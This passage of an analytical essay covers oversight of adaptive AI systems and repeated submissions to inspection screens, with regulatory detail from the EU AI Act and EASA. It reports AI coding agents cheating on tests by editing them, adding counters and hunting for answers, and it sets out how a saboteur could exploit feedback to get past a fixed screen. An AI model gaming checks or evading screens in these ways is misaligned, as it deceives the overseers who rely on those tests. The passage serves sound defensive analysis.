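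The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so the Act could well apply to an AI gate controller. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new compliance assessment. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. For most high-risk systems of this kind, the provider does that assessment itself, so the exception depends heavily on the provider's honesty.

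Article 15 of the Act adds a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence what it later learns from. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. The gate program that learned from its operators shows how such a loop can start. It opened the gate, the operators closed it, and the program used their response as evidence about the right threshold.

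European aviation guidance is stricter. The second edition of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covers only models "frozen" at approval and excludes models that learn in service. EASA also says it will at first keep AI components out of the most safety-critical functions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the rules EASA has since proposed would prevent safety-related AI systems from adapting or learning continuously. EASA drafted these rules in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so aviation may end up with a tighter limit than the Act sets. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition, which extends the guidance to models trained by trial and error and to systems that operate with no person present.

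These rules mostly concern changes to the model, but an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same. The FDA's current glossary describes a locked model as one whose "parameters or configuration cannot be updated". The pumping-station agent has frozen weights and a growing file of notes. It is locked if the notes count as input, because the same notes and the same alarm will always produce the same response once the random numbers are fixed. If they count as part of its configuration, it is an adaptive system that changes every day. Even the Patriot's clock could go in either category, depending on whether its count of tenths of a second is an input or part of the system.

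EASA's guidance comes closer to addressing this because it also requires applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, down to the data the model will receive. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, those conditions might include the range of distances, angles and weather. An applicant could write a similar list for the gate program with ten standard messages. But it is hard to see what the list would contain for an agent that reads free text, browses the web and keeps its own notes.

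## What if the artifact's author can keep submitting new versions?

A gate program's author can learn from each rejection before writing the next version, so the program can end up adapted to the engineers who inspect it, even if it stores no notes and reads only its sensors.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose the company uses a screen, a routine inspection that accepts or rejects each program, and it misses 5% of bad ones. A saboteur who submits one bad program has a 5% chance of getting it through. If the saboteur submits 20 bad programs and the screen's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

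| Bad submissions | Screen misses 5% | Screen misses 1% | Screen misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |

A screen's mistakes on different versions are rarely independent. If twenty programs contain the same suspicious line, the screen will probably catch all of them, so a saboteur who reuses that line does worse than the table suggests. A saboteur who tries a different hiding place each time may do better, because they need to find only one blind spot in the screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which an AI could get harmful training data past a fixed screen, given enough attempts.

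### What a rejection gives away

When engineers explain why they rejected a version, they give the author information about their tests as well as another chance to pass. Suppose they run every version through the same 40 scenarios and name the first one that goes wrong. The author can add a special case for each scenario they name. After at most 40 rejections, the program passes all 40 scenarios, but it may still fail in any other situation.

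Statisticians know this problem from reusing a test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 made-up records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, which nobody can predict more than half the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in one half of the records, kept those that also held up in the other half, and combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. When the analyst tested the predictor on that second half, it seemed to be right more than 63% of the time. On new records it was right about 50% of the time. The second half was no longer a fair test because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

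Dwork and colleagues also give a limit on the damage. Suppose the tests would wrongly pass any particular bad program with probability β, and the author has received k bits of feedback. There are at most 2^k different things the author could have heard, and so at most 2^k programs it might submit next. The chance that the next one wrongly passes is therefore at most

2^k · β.

If β is one in a million, ten bits of feedback raise this limit to about one in a thousand. Twenty bits raise it above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. A 500-character explanation can carry 4,000 bits.

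A bare "rejected" is much safer. An author that reaches a twentieth attempt has received "rejected" nineteen times and nothing else, so it could have written all twenty programs in advance. By the same reasoning, the chance that any of them gets through is at most 20β, or 20 in a million.

This protection depends on β being small for every program the author might write. β is small for common faults if the engineers keep randomly chosen tests secret. But a program that misbehaves for one minute in twenty years will pass almost any set of random trials on the first attempt, so withholding the reasons won't help.

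### Lessons from competitions

Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same problem when contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to exploit this:

1. Submit many random lists of yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

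Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. In one experiment, the public score used 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers. The final list scored well on those 4,000 but no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

With k submissions and n hidden answers, the error in the public score can grow like √(k/n). Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best and otherwise repeats that best score. The error then grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises (log k / n)^(1/3) by only about a quarter.

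Ordinary contestants may do little harm even without the Ladder. Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a competition on the website Kaggle and found little sign that the public scores had become inaccurate. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder. An AI author that uses every detail of its feedback would behave more like the attacker.

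The Ladder also gets weaker if one contestant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The water company would have this problem if three suppliers sent it programs written by the same AI model.

### Tests that select for passing tests

Letting an author keep submitting new versions can go wrong even if the author doesn't want to deceive anyone. Coding agents often work inside a search program that repeatedly prompts them for new versions and keeps the one with the best test results. In the SpecBench experiments, one such search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead kept the fake compiler with the memorised answers, which passed none of the hidden tests, because it passed 97% of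 the visible ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that fakes like this were rare, but that longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. Making the visible tests harder narrowed the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models break instructions to pass a test. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The models were told to follow the instructions and report any faulty test. GPT-5 passed 76% of realistic tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong expected answer. Some models edited the tests, and one added a counter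 to its program so that it could return a different answer the second time a test gave it the same input.

When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Their success rate on the original, possible tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, so the feedback helped honest work too.

Those models are more than a year old, and later results vary widely. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on cybersecurity tasks. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*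 reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios.

Opus 5.5 did very differently on the last two tests, so a single rate depends as much on the scenarios as on the model. Even the lowest rate matters for an author that works all day, because a model with a 0.8% chance of cheating in each of 100 independent situations has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

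How often a model cheats seems to depend more on its training than on its intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and it doesn't assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 hard programming tasks after removing every copy of the solution. Nearly all of the models searched for one anyway, usually after honest work had stalled. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments that had accidentally left the answers accessible.

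Cheating can also make a test useless for its original purpose. The testing organisation METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time people take to do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be unacceptable. Maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed automated tests, and judged about half of them not good enough to merge. That figure is adjusted for the fact that the maintainers also rejected some human patches that their projects had accepted. The agents had only one attempt each and could probably have fixed many of the problems if someone had explained them, so an inspector who gives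 no reasons loses some work that could have been fixed.

### What restores the advantage, and what it costs

The company can draw new tests for every version. Dwork and colleagues note that collecting fresh data each time used to be the only known safe approach. Fifty versions with 3,000 trials each require 150,000 trials. That takes little effort in a simulator, but a lot if an engineer has to work out the right answer for each trial.

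New tests can also help a saboteur who resubmits the same bad program. If it failed the old tests, it will fail them again, but it may pass a new set by chance. The engineers should therefore run the old tests as well as the new ones. They also need to vary the kind of test, because an author can learn what kind to expect without knowing the next test.

Fixed public tests become unreliable fastest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning this popular set of coding tasks, partly because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that test material has ended up in models' training data. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent built to exploit weaknesses in how such tests are scored. The agent got full marks on six of them without solving any tasks.

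Giving less feedback hurts honest authors the most. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the possible tasks. The company could compromise by using two sets of tests, explaining every failure on the first set and saying only "accepted" or "rejected" on the second. Kaggle similarly bases its public scores on one part of the data and its final ranking on another. The company would have to pay for twice as many tests, and an honest author might fail the second set repeatedly without knowing why.

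Letting the author report that a task can't be done as written can also reduce cheating. This option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on the tasks with contradictory tests, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

A limit of three attempts reduces the saboteur's chance in the original example from 64% to 14%. But if honest authors have a 40% chance of getting each version right, 22% of them will fail all three times. The limit also counts only the attempts the company sees. An author with a copy of the screen can practise in private without limit, so the company has to keep the screen secret, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes.

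The company gains most by treating a rejection as evidence about the author. A saboteur can reach a twentieth attempt only if the company has caught it nineteen times and kept accepting its submissions. If the company stops dealing with an author the first time it catches sabotage, the saboteur's total chance of success is 5%, however many programs it was willing to write.

How soon to stop accepting new versions depends on how often honest authors produce something equally suspicious. Suppose one author in 100 sabotages every program, the screen catches 95% of sabotage, and 1% of honest programs look just as bad. After one catch, the chance that the author is a saboteur is about 49%. After two, it is about 99%. But if the fault is an ordinary bug of a kind the screen finds in 30% of honest programs, one catch raises the chance only from 1% to about 3%. Before the engineers send a program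 back, they therefore have to find out what the fault would have done. If it is serious, they should also inspect everything else the author has delivered.

This is harder to do if only a few AI models are good enough for the job. A developer may offer to retrain a model that the company has caught misbehaving. But if it retrains the model until the misbehaviour stops showing up in tests, it is again submitting new versions until one passes, with the trained weights as the artifact. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was obvious. The Decoder quotes METR's warning that future models that behave much better "may have learned to evade detection".

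The company can also discard a suspicious program and have a different author build a new one from the specification. If the second author never sees the first program, it can't copy a planted failure from it. AI has made rebuilding cheap. Zhao and colleagues spent about $39,000, or $19 a run, on roughly 2,000 runs of tasks whose reference solutions average 19,500 lines. Many of the resulting programs failed the hidden tests, though, so the company would have to inspect the replacement as carefully as the original.

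A rebuild helps only if the two authors are really different, since two copies of one model may plant the same failure or make the same mistake. It also needs a specification that the first author didn't write, because the second author would reproduce any gap the first left in it.
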